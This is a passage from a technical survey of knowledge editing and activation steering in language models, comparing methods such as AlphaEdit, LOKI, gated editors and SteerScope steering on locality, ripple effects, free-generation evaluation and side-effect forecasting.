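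The justification is that training builds $W$ from the training keys. Each gradient step adds a column vector times a key, so if $W$ started near zero, it maps any direction absent from every training key to nearly zero. Eskandar and colleagues prove this on the further assumption that keys have changed little since training. But preserving other facts requires the converse, that any direction $W$ maps to zero is absent from the training keys, and the converse is false. Suppose a one-row $W$ learned from the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) with equal weight, so that $W = (2, 0)$. It maps the second coordinate to zero, yet both keys have a component of size 1 there. Adding 1 to the second entry of $W$ would shift the first key's value by 1 and the second's by −1.

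LOKI doesn't guarantee that an edit affects only the chosen facts, but it works rather well. The null space of the weights is closer to AlphaEdit's null space than a random subspace is. In an ablation over 1,000 ZsRE edits, adding the projection raised locality from 49% to 88% and efficacy from 83% to 91%. LOKI also caps the size of each update and uses only 1,000 of the available null directions on this benchmark, and these limits probably contribute too.

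The table shows how each method did on Llama3-8B, with AlphaEdit's efficacy and locality from the same test in the last column.

| Method and test | Efficacy | Locality | General ability | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit, 10,000 CounterFact edits, one at a time | 73.2% | 10.2% | MMLU 57.4 | 0% / 0% |
| EvoEdit, 2,000 CounterFact edits | 99.7% | 70.0% | Four benchmarks, mostly stable | 98.9% / 67.9% |
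| EvoEdit, 10,000 CounterFact edits, batches of 100 | 98.3% | 63.9% | No test | 66.8% / 51.8% |
| LOKI, 1,000 ZsRE edits, one at a time | 91% | 88% | No test | 76% / 65% |

These rows cannot be used to rank the three methods. EvoEdit made its edits in batches of 100, so it changed the weights only 100 times in its longest test, compared with 10,000 times for BetaEdit. EvoEdit's scores also seem to follow the older CounterFact convention, which measures only whether the model gives one answer a higher probability than another. In EvoEdit's longest test, MEMIT scored 49.7% for efficacy and 51.5% for locality, about what guessing would give. LOKI's locality score measures how often the edited model agrees with the unedited model, whether or not the unedited model was right.

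LOKI's advantage over AlphaEdit in locality also varies with the task. After 600 edits that each corrected a whole sentence in a generated biography, locality was 85% with LOKI and 5% with AlphaEdit. On descriptions of new entities, with GPT-J and only 75 edits, it was 81% with LOKI and 97% with AlphaEdit.

A projected update can also lose its protection after the editor has computed it. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) had ten parties edit copies of GPT-2 XL separately with AlphaEdit and then merged the updates. The standard merging rule multiplies each update by a weighting matrix after the projection, which can make the update affect preserved keys again. Up to 14% of the merged update lay outside the null space. Making all 5,000 edits in one place gave 97.1% edit success and 64.4% locality, while merging gave 79.7% and 60.2%. A rule that builds the projection into the merging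 weights restored locality and most of the edit success.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. The experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one token over a few adjacent layers. If the model gives the right answer again, those activations carry the fact. In one example, noise lowered the probability the model assigned to "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location from 92.3% to 0.1%. On average, restoring MLP activations had the largest effect in early to middle layers, so those seemed the natural layers to edit.

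In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at the layers where causal tracing locates it, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Yet ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

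Those figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because nearly every ROME edit succeeded at nearly every layer, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, along with other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The erasure result is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it.

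Tracing did help choose the token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than it does at other tokens. This is consistent with BetaEdit's failure at the last token of the prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what the others contribute.

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism. A rank-one edit adds $(b\cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. Subtracting from the activation $x$ its component along some vector $v$, which need not have unit length, changes the output by $-(v\cdot x)\,Wv$. The two can be made to match closely with

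$$v = \alpha W^{+}a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The first part makes $Wv$ point along $a$. The second part, $u$, has no effect on $Wv$, so it is free to make $v\cdot x$ track $b\cdot x$. The edit can therefore recognise its subject from parts of the key that $W$ discards and write the new answer along a direction that was idle, which is the dormant path of the toy network with three hidden units.

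They built such a match for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. Between layers 20 and 35, it closely reproduced the edits' success and their overall disturbance to the model. Without $u$, the intervention produced less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. They expect similar edits to be possible in most MLP layers along a signal's route, because they expect those layers to contain dormant paths.

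The reliance on $u$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any edit would show it, including one at a layer that did store the fact. Most directions in an MLP's hidden space lie largely in the null space of $W$, and ROME computes $b$ from the keys without using $W$. ROME's formula provides a better argument. It uses a key, a new value and the statistics of other keys. The old matrix enters only through $Wk_*$, which the formula subtracts whether or not it contained the old answer, so the same algebra would work on a matrix that had never stored a fact.

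LOKI comes close to demonstrating this directly, because each of its edits is designed to respond only to input directions that did not affect the matrix's output just before the edit, and 91% of the edits still worked after 1,000. LOKI also chooses layers separately for each fact, favoring those whose activations depend strongly on the model's final layer and weakly on the input. On Llama3-8B it mostly chose late layers, far from the usual layers 4 to 8. When Eskandar and colleagues used these layer choices in AlphaEdit, its efficacy after 1,000 ZsRE edits rose from 76% to 94% and its locality from 65% to 78%, but its score on rephrased questions fell from 88% to 80%. Similarly, Muratore and Mathis found that activation subspaces identified by DAS gave no better control than principal components.

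A successful edit shows that the key at that layer and token distinguishes the subject from others, and that later layers act on the value written there. It is not evidence that the layer held the old fact, or that the old fact is gone. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with the landmark and the city reversed need two separate edits, so changing one leaves the other in place. Finding where a model stores a fact requires studying the unedited model, but changing the fact doesn't require knowing where it is stored. The layer to edit can be chosen by testing edits on a separate set of facts and scoring neighbours as well as targets, after as many edits as the model will eventually receive.

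## Making an edit reach what follows from it and nothing else

Changing one fact usually requires changing some others. Suppose an editor changes the president of the United States from A to B in a model's weights. The model should then name B however someone words the question, and name B's spouse when asked who is married to the president. Its answers about the country's capital and currency should stay the same, and so should its answer to "Who is A married to?", because A's marriage doesn't depend on who is president.

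Similar wording is a poor guide to which answers should change. An edit that changes the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" should also change the answer to "Who lives in the White House?", even though the two questions have almost no words in common. It should not change the answer to "What is the capital of the United States?", which is worded much more like the edited question. The effect of a weight edit on a question depends only on the keys that the edited layer computes for it, so questions with similar keys get similar changes, whether or not one fact follows from the other.

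### Three keys

Suppose three keys have length 1: $e$ for the edited prompt, $r$ for a rephrasing of it, and $p$ for a fact to protect, such as the capital. Suppose also that the cosine is 0.9 between $e$ and $r$, 0.6 between $e$ and $p$, and 0.8 between $r$ and $p$. A rank-one edit gives each key $x$ a share $b\cdot x$ of the intended change, for some vector $b$ with $b\cdot e = 1$.

The smallest such update uses $b = e$, so the rephrasing receives 0.9 of the change and the capital 0.6. To protect the capital exactly, as a perfect null-space projection would, $b$ has to be perpendicular to $p$. The smallest update that meets both conditions uses

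$$b = \frac{e - 0.6\,p}{1 - 0.6^2}$$

and the rephrasing then receives $(0.9 - 0.6\times 0.8)/0.64$, or about 0.66. The table compares this with two updates that also use the rephrasing's key.

| Smallest update that | Edited prompt | Rephrasing | Capital | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes the edit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| makes the edit and protects the capital | 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.25 |
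| makes the edit on both wordings | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| does all three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.72 |

The last row shows that an editor who knows which rephrasing matters can avoid the loss in the second row. This takes an update 72% larger than the smallest one, which will typically disturb the facts that nobody listed by 72% more.

An editor that can use only one key has to compromise. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that a rank-one edit has the strongest average effect across all the ways of asking for a fact when it uses the mean of their keys. In the example, the mean of $e$ and $r$, scaled to length 1, gives both wordings 0.97 of the change but raises the capital's share from 0.60 to 0.72. The paper also proves that no single rank-one edit works for both a question and its reverse, which is consistent with Meng and colleagues needing two edits for the Space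 Needle and Seattle.

### An impossibility theorem and its proof

In a doctoral thesis, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general once a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The theorem concerns one weight matrix that maps $n$ unit keys $w_1, \dots, w_n$ in $d$ dimensions to their values. It assumes that the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is above 1, that no two keys have a cosine larger than $c/\sqrt{d}$ in either direction, and that the squared cosines between one key and all the others sum to at most $c^2\alpha$. For any update $\Delta W$ that moves the value of key $i$ from $v_i$ to $v_i'$, the claimed bound is

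$$\mathbb{E}_{j\neq i}\,\lVert \Delta W\,w_j\rVert \;\geq\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert v_i' - v_i\rVert\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

The left side is the average disturbance to the other keys. "Perfect generalisation" here means only that the edit works exactly on its own key, so the theorem does not cover rephrasings or facts that follow from the edit, such as who the president's spouse is.

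The proof starts from the smallest update that makes the edit, which disturbs every other key in proportion to its cosine with the edited key. A correction could cancel these disturbances, but it must not affect the edited key, so it has only $d-1$ free parameters per output coordinate to satisfy $n-1$ conditions. Guo concludes that $n-d$ keys must stay disturbed, each by at least $c/\sqrt{d}$ times the size of the edit.

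That conclusion does not follow from the assumptions. They set a maximum for the cosines, but the proof needs a minimum, which it takes from the case of keys that point in random directions. A small counterexample has three dimensions and four keys. The edited key is (0, 0, 1), and the other three lie 120 degrees apart in the plane of the first two coordinates. All cosines are 0 or −0.5, so the assumptions hold with $c \approx 0.87$. The smallest update changes nothing in that plane, so it disturbs none of the other keys, whereas the bound requires an average disturbance of 12.5% of the edit.

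A weaker claim holds. If the edited key is a weighted sum of other keys, a linear update can't change its value without changing the value of at least one of those keys. Random keys almost always satisfy this condition when $n$ exceeds $d$. For such keys, the smallest achievable root-mean-square disturbance is roughly $\sqrt{(1-1/\alpha)/d}$ times the size of the edit, so Guo's formula has the right dependence on $d$. With the thesis's values for Llama-2 7B, $d = 4096$ and $\alpha = 2.1$, this is about 1.1% of the edit. Perfect locality is impossible in this case, but one edit barely affects a typical other fact.

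Guo then adds up the disturbances and finds that Llama-2 7B can take about 13 edits before the total exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. Each edit adds about 0.008, assuming that all of them push a given fact the same way. If they pushed in unrelated directions, as the proof itself assumes, the limit would be around 160 edits. Guo also calibrated the tolerance to the point where forgetting becomes measurable, so it is not surprising that the prediction roughly matches the results for ROME, whose retention of unrelated facts fell from 99.1% after one edit to 84.1% after 15.

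Other editors can make far more edits than this. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B. The edited model scored 97% on the edited prompts and 92% on rephrasings, but locality fell from 88% after 100 edits to 74% after 1,000. The damage does build up, but more slowly than the figure of 13 edits would suggest.

The valid part of the theorem applies to linear updates to a single layer. It doesn't extend to a whole network, where later layers may dampen a small disturbance and the answer changes only if another answer scores higher. It also doesn't apply to an edit that depends non-linearly on the key.

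### Ripple effects

Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the changes that an edit causes in related facts. Early benchmarks showed that editing methods mostly failed to produce the desired ripple effects. MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that chain an edited fact with others, and RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests both what should follow from an edit and what should stay unchanged.

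*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the RippleEdits criteria with an edit that changes who a model names as the musician Prince's sibling. The model's answers should also change for the sibling's profession, the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", and the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded it. Its answer for Prince's mother should stay the same.

In *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 single edits, AlphaEdit's edits carried over to every alias but to only 48% of questions like "profession of the sibling". AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored 0% on questions that reach the subject through another entity, like the one about Paisley Park. This is roughly the expected result for edits triggered by the subject's key, because these questions never name the subject.

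Unwanted ripples are just as common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editors to GPT-J and checked the facts around each edit. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit was above average on both measures, at 66.8% and 71.2%. Damage rose with the similarity between the edited key and the protected ones, as in the three-key example. Propagation was highest at moderate similarity, perhaps because two facts with nearly the same key are hard to change in different ways. These are correlations across naturally occurring edits, so they don't show that similarity causes either effect.

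Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans the facts to change and the facts to preserve together:

1. List related facts that should change, using logical rules, and nearby facts that should not.
2. Choose new values $v_i$ for all the facts to change at once, by minimising the loss below.
3. Refuse the whole edit if the planned values fail to produce the main answer or more than one of the related answers.
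4. Otherwise write the values into the weights with an AlphaEdit-style projected update.

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the new answers $o_i^*$. The second penalises large changes ($\alpha$ is now just a weight), and penalises them more when the key $k_i$ is close to a protected key, because $d_i$ is the largest cosine between $k_i$ and any protected key. In the three-key example, $d$ is 0.6 for the edited prompt and 0.8 for the rephrasing. The third term keeps the values of two facts close if their keys are close, because a single matrix would need a large update to map close keys to distant values.

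The table gives results, in percent, for Llama3-8B after 839 RippleEdits requests. Propagation is the average of three of the benchmark's measures, and preservation is the average of two. SAKE, which steers activations instead of editing weights, was among the strongest earlier methods.

| Method | Edited fact | Propagation | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 55.4 | 48.6 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 59.4 | 54.2 |
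| JNO | 96.2 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| JNO, no penalty on large changes | 94.8 | 66.2 | 50.4 |
| JNO, no link between related values | 95.0 | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| JNO, no refusals | 98.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |

One penalty mainly keeps an edit from affecting anything unrelated, and the other mainly extends the edit to its consequences. Surprisingly, refusing only 3.7% of requests, about 31 edits, improved both of JNO's averages by around six points, even though the scores still count the refused requests. The most likely explanation is that a few badly fitting edits had been damaging the rest.

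JNO lowers success on the edited fact itself by three points, and about a third of the related facts still come out wrong. The test is also somewhat easy, because every editor received the list of related facts. A high propagation score therefore partly means that the editor stored what it was given. Nobody can list everything that follows from a new president, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that holding back some of the related facts would be a stronger test.

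### Testing edits with free generation

Many published success rates come from teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next token. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" A model that would have begun with "Juan" is still given "Horacio" before producing the second word. If it then produces "Coppola", it gets half the marks, even though a user would have seen the wrong name.

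Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editors on ordinary questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. They then changed the test conditions one at a time on Llama-3-8b, with these success rates in percent:

| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
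| Teacher forcing | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Free generation, cut to the answer's length | 96.7 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| The same text, marked by a language model | 95.4 | 88.6 | 70.0 |
| Free generation until the model stops | 47.8 | 46.1 | 4.6 |

Teacher forcing accounts for only a small part of the drop for ROME and MEMIT, and most of the drop appears when the model has to end its answer by itself. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This is a problem for users, but it is different from failing to store the fact. A prompt with instructions reduced the problem, and ROME then scored 55.6%.

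Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, compared newer editors' exact-match scores with and without teacher forcing. Without it, AlphaEdit's score fell from 96.2% to 78.0% and UltraEdit's from 89.9% to 58.5%, but the unedited model's score also fell, from 45.7% to 18.1%. AlphaEdit's gain over the unedited model was therefore larger without teacher forcing (60 points) than with it (50). Teacher forcing overstates how often an edited model is right, but not necessarily how much the edit helped.

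Some edits also fail when the prompt includes the old answer. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old and new answers, and models that had just generated the new answer often picked the old one. This fits the earlier finding that a successful edit need not remove the old fact. Listing the old answer in the prompt may make models more likely to choose it, but users also mention outdated facts in their prompts.

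Newer papers have started to test edits without teacher forcing. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation one of its main measures. *KLOD* (2026) finds similar behaviour with and without teacher forcing, but its locality on CounterFact after 3,000 edits is only 44.75% on Llama3-8B.

### Storing edits outside the weights

A non-linear rule avoids the trade-off in the three-key example. If the editor applies the change in full, but only when a query's cosine with $e$ exceeds 0.85, both wordings get the whole change and the capital does not change at all. Gated editors work this way. They leave the original weights alone, store each edit separately, and apply it only when the input passes a test (the gate) for being in scope.

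SERAC (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to decide whether a question falls within the scope of an edit, and sends in-scope questions to a second model. GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) attaches a table of edits to one layer and uses an entry when the layer's activation falls within a set distance of the entry's key. WISE (Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains edits into a side memory and uses a router to select either that memory or the original weights.

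HoReN, the method of Fang and colleagues, keeps GRACE's table but changes how the gate compares keys:

1. Scale the query and the stored keys to length 1, so that only direction counts.
2. Compute a weighted average of the stored keys that strongly favours those most similar to the query.
3. Move the query a tenth of the way towards that average.
4. Apply the closest edit if its cosine with the moved query exceeds a threshold.

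The extra step moves a rephrasing towards the one stored key it usually resembles, but barely moves an unrelated query, which resembles no key in particular. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, success on rephrasings was 7% with GRACE's distance rule, 33% with cosine similarity, and 93% with the extra step. A looser threshold may give part of the gain from 33% to 93%, since the step raises a cosine of 0.80 with a dominant key to about 0.84. Locality stayed at 99%, but it was only about 65% on a benchmark whose protected questions share subjects and relations with the edits, where AlphaEdit scored 19%.

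*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) applies a similar design to questions about images. The system retrieves a stored edit as a candidate, then runs a separate scope check to determine whether to use it.

### When the gate is wrong

A linear edit that spills over disturbs a neighbouring fact slightly, whereas a gate that opens wrongly applies the whole edit, so a question about the capital may get the new president's name. If a gate opens for a share $f$ of out-of-scope questions and stays closed for a share $m$ of in-scope ones, generalisation can hardly exceed $1-m$, and locality will be close to $1-f$ if most false openings change the answer.

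Edits often miss questions they should affect. When Yang and colleagues put a task instruction in front of the question, GRACE's success fell from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing, because the instruction moved the activation outside the stored edit's radius.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) measured both kinds of error on RippleEdits, using free generation and 100 edits. INLAY is Singh's gated editor, which raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens during generation. The last row shows results for the unedited model with the new fact in the prompt. Each cell gives propagation and then preservation, in percent.

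| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 / 17.0 | 4.3 / 37.2 |
| ROME | 16.6 / 6.3 | 16.5 / 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 / 8.2 | 20.6 / 9.3 |
| WISE | 47.7 / 7.3 | 5.1 / 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 / 5.1 | 34.6 / 17.0 |
| New fact in the prompt | 45.7 / 27.6 | 45.3 / 40.8 |

WISE changed far too much on GPT-J and almost nothing on Qwen, apparently because its gate opened too often on GPT-J and hardly at all on Qwen. The comparison isn't quite even, since WISE accumulated its edits while the other editors made one at a time. The prompt did best overall, probably because the model can reason with a fact it has just read, whereas INLAY can only repeat the fact. When asked for the president's spouse, INLAY can either name the president or not intervene, and neither produces the right answer unless the system first splits the question into steps.

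INLAY's gate also shows why a stricter threshold may not help. On multi-step questions, it opened wrongly about 18% of the time. Raising the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong matches also had confidence scores above 0.97. Requiring the best match to score higher than the second-best by a set margin worked better. In a separate test with 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, a margin of 0.15 raised locality from 57% to 100%.

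The usual tests of gated editors can hide these errors. Singh tried every possible action on 1,689 benchmark questions. Every question asked for an edited fact, so ignoring the stored edits was never the only way to answer correctly, and a gate that always opened would not have lowered the score. After Singh removed the relevant edit for half of the questions, ignoring the store became the only correct choice on 52 of them. This criticism applies to the questions that score the edits themselves, but not to every editing benchmark, since CounterFact also includes neighbouring facts to measure locality.

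In use, a model gets far more questions outside the scope of its edits than inside it. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns an edited fact. If a gate wrongly opens for just 1% of the rest, then for every question it corrects, it would apply an edit to about 100 whose answers should have stayed the same.

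## Steering one behaviour without shifting others

A gate can stop a weight edit from affecting unrelated questions because the edit concerns one fact. Steering usually targets something broader, such as how readily a model refuses requests, and in its basic form it adds the same vector at every token of every prompt. This makes side effects harder to avoid, so the operator has to decide how large a side effect to accept for a given amount of the intended behaviour.

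### Obtaining and applying a direction

The most common steering direction is a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) obtained a direction for harmlessness by pairing requests such as "How do I hotwire a car?" with both a refusal and a compliant answer.

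A vector can instead be trained by gradient descent, either to make the steered model more likely to write a set of example responses or to make its output match a source run, as in CDAS. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that varies from token to token. A third option is to use a feature from a sparse autoencoder, whose direction is already in the autoencoder's dictionary. Hypernetworks such as HyperSteer produce a vector from a written description, so the operator doesn't have to train a new one for each behaviour.

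The layer matters a great deal. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* first found the layers at which steering reliably changed the target behaviour and then chose one near the middle of that range, such as layer 16 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B. The paper also scales the strength $\alpha$ by the typical length $\bar n$ of an activation at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, so $\alpha = 0.5$ adds a vector half as long as a typical activation. The largest strengths that left the text coherent were between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, but between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. The strength therefore has to be chosen separately for each model.

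### A comparison of 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, the broadest evaluation suite so far. It compares 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. In each test, the model should work one of 500 concepts into its answers. Most methods learned each concept from 72 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other not.

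A language model judged how clearly each answer expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers measured side effects with eleven scores:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, which the same judge scored from 0 to 2;
- knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems (MATH) and strict instruction following (IFEval);
- truthfulness, two measures of social bias, the success rate of harmful requests, and the rate at which the model refuses harmless ones.

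For each strength, they compared every score with the unsteered model's score, divided the loss by the width of the scale, and averaged the eleven results with equal weights:

$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on score } j}{\text{range of score } j}$$

A fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 or in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 50% counts as a loss of 0.1. Improvements count as negative losses. Plotting the composite against concept expression at every strength gives each method a curve instead of a single score.

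Trained interventions had better trade-off curves between concept expression and side effects than methods that only compute a direction from activations, perhaps because training gives them feedback on the model's behaviour. But none of the activation methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger composite side effect. For this comparison, another language model wrote the prompt for each concept.

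The table shows some of the underlying results for English prompts and 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. Each cell gives the gain in concept expression, then the loss in relevance, both on the 0 to 2 scale.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 0.11 | 1.08 / 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 / 0.30 | 1.45 / 0.51 |
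| A-PSR (trained, every layer) | 1.31 / 0.48 | 1.41 / 0.20 |
| LoReFT (trained, four-dimensional subspace) | 1.21 / 0.42 | 1.23 / 0.39 |
| HyperSteer (hypernetwork) | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.25 / 0.44 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.38 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.30 |

A-PSR, the all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt on both models. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the eleven scores fell by an average of 11 or 12% of their ranges. A prompt gives only one combination of effect and side effects, so prompting is not better for every purpose. An operator who needs a stronger effect than the written prompt gives can get one from A-PSR by accepting larger side effects. On the 9B model, the blunter fixed prompt also gave a stronger effect, but it reduced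 relevance more than A-PSR did.

### Does the result depend on the weighting or the models?

Equal weights are a somewhat arbitrary choice, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights and recalculated the composite for each. They checked whether any other method, at any strength, combined stronger concept expression with smaller side effects than the written prompt. In 99.8% of uniform draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model, no method did. When the draws put nearly all the weight on a few scores, those shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Some methods beat prompting on particular scores, so an operator who cares about only one or two would do better to compare methods on those scores directly.

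This test varies the weights but not the list of scores, and it treats the measured scores as exact. Five of the eleven scores come from the probabilities the model gives to listed answers. When the model only has to choose an option, a prompt asking it to mention a concept need not affect its answer, but a steering vector still alters its activations. This probably favours prompting in the comparison, though it is also a real advantage in use.

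The evidence across models is thinner. Both models belong to the Gemma-2 family, and every single-layer method steered them at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Single-layer PSR gained 0.78 on the smaller model and 1.22 on the larger, but the design doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of model size.

*Steer Like the LLM* reports that A-PSR beat prompting on the AxBench benchmark and set a new record, using the same two Gemma models as SteerScope. AxBench scores a response by the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, and SteerScope's data show the same advantage on that measure. A-PSR raised the harmonic mean by 0.95 on the 2B model and 1.18 on the 9B model, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for the written prompt. The result seems to contradict SteerScope's because AxBench leaves out nine of the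 scores that SteerScope includes. Even within AxBench, all of A-PSR's advantage came from stronger concept expression, and relevance fell noticeably on the 2B model.

A-PSR's lead also depended on having enough examples. When SteerScope trained A-PSR on 24 labelled responses per concept instead of 144, the written prompt scored higher on both models (0.79 against 0.63, and 1.06 against 0.91). *Steer Like the LLM* found that adding steering to a prompt consistently improved instruction following over the prompt alone, but made the output of some models somewhat less coherent.

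Tests in English may underestimate side effects in other languages. When SteerScope tested the 2B model on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, most methods still expressed the concept about as well as in English. But the loss in relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods with a usable effect. For HyperSteer, it rose from 0.34 to 0.72.

### Forecasting which behaviours will move

Benchmarks like these measure general abilities, but steering can also change other behaviours that no benchmark covers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures 67 behaviours, ranging from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests. The researchers steered each behaviour they could, at five strengths and on 96 prompts, and had a language model score every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 responses per steered model.

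Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths that left the text coherent. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation: steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. Many apparently separate side effects, such as giving more examples or volunteering next steps, are therefore part of the same shift.

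The cosine similarity between two steering directions can't predict side effects in general, though operators have often used it to try. It has the same value whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the side effects can differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The best version of the cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

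The paper's own forecast uses only unsteered outputs and the steering direction. It has two parts, both fitted by linear regression on one to two thousand ordinary responses. A matrix $W$ predicts the activation a few layers after the steering site from the activation at the site. A probe $r_j$ predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the later activation. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ is then

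$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A positive value means that behaviour $j$ should increase. The effects can be asymmetric. For example, suppose $W$ leaves activations unchanged, the directions for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −0.3) and (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness should raise uncertainty by 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty should lower thoroughness by 0.3. The cosine between the two directions is 0, so it would predict no effect either way.

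The researchers tested the forecast on steering directions whose effects they had held back. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes across the behaviours that had a reliable probe.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine, adjusted for the spread of activations | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
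| Probe without $W$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with $W$ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copying the most similar measured direction | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast is better than the cosine but far from the limit. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes, since replacing $W$ with the actual change in activations helped only a little. Copying from a similar direction does better still, but requires having already steered the model many times.

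The forecast was also not clearly better than the plain cosine at predicting the sign of a change. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The cosine got 66 to 75% of its own largest predictions right, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, so it can include the 15 to 20 behaviours per model that had no working steering direction.

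For the size of a change, the affected behaviour matters more than the one being steered. If an operator checks the five behaviours that the forecast ranks highest, between one and two of them will typically be among the most strongly affected tenth. Ranking behaviours by how much they moved under all other steering directions finds two or three, though that too requires earlier measurements. The forecast is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure first than for declaring a direction safe. An operator could screen a new direction as follows:

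1. Check that the direction changes its own target behaviour.
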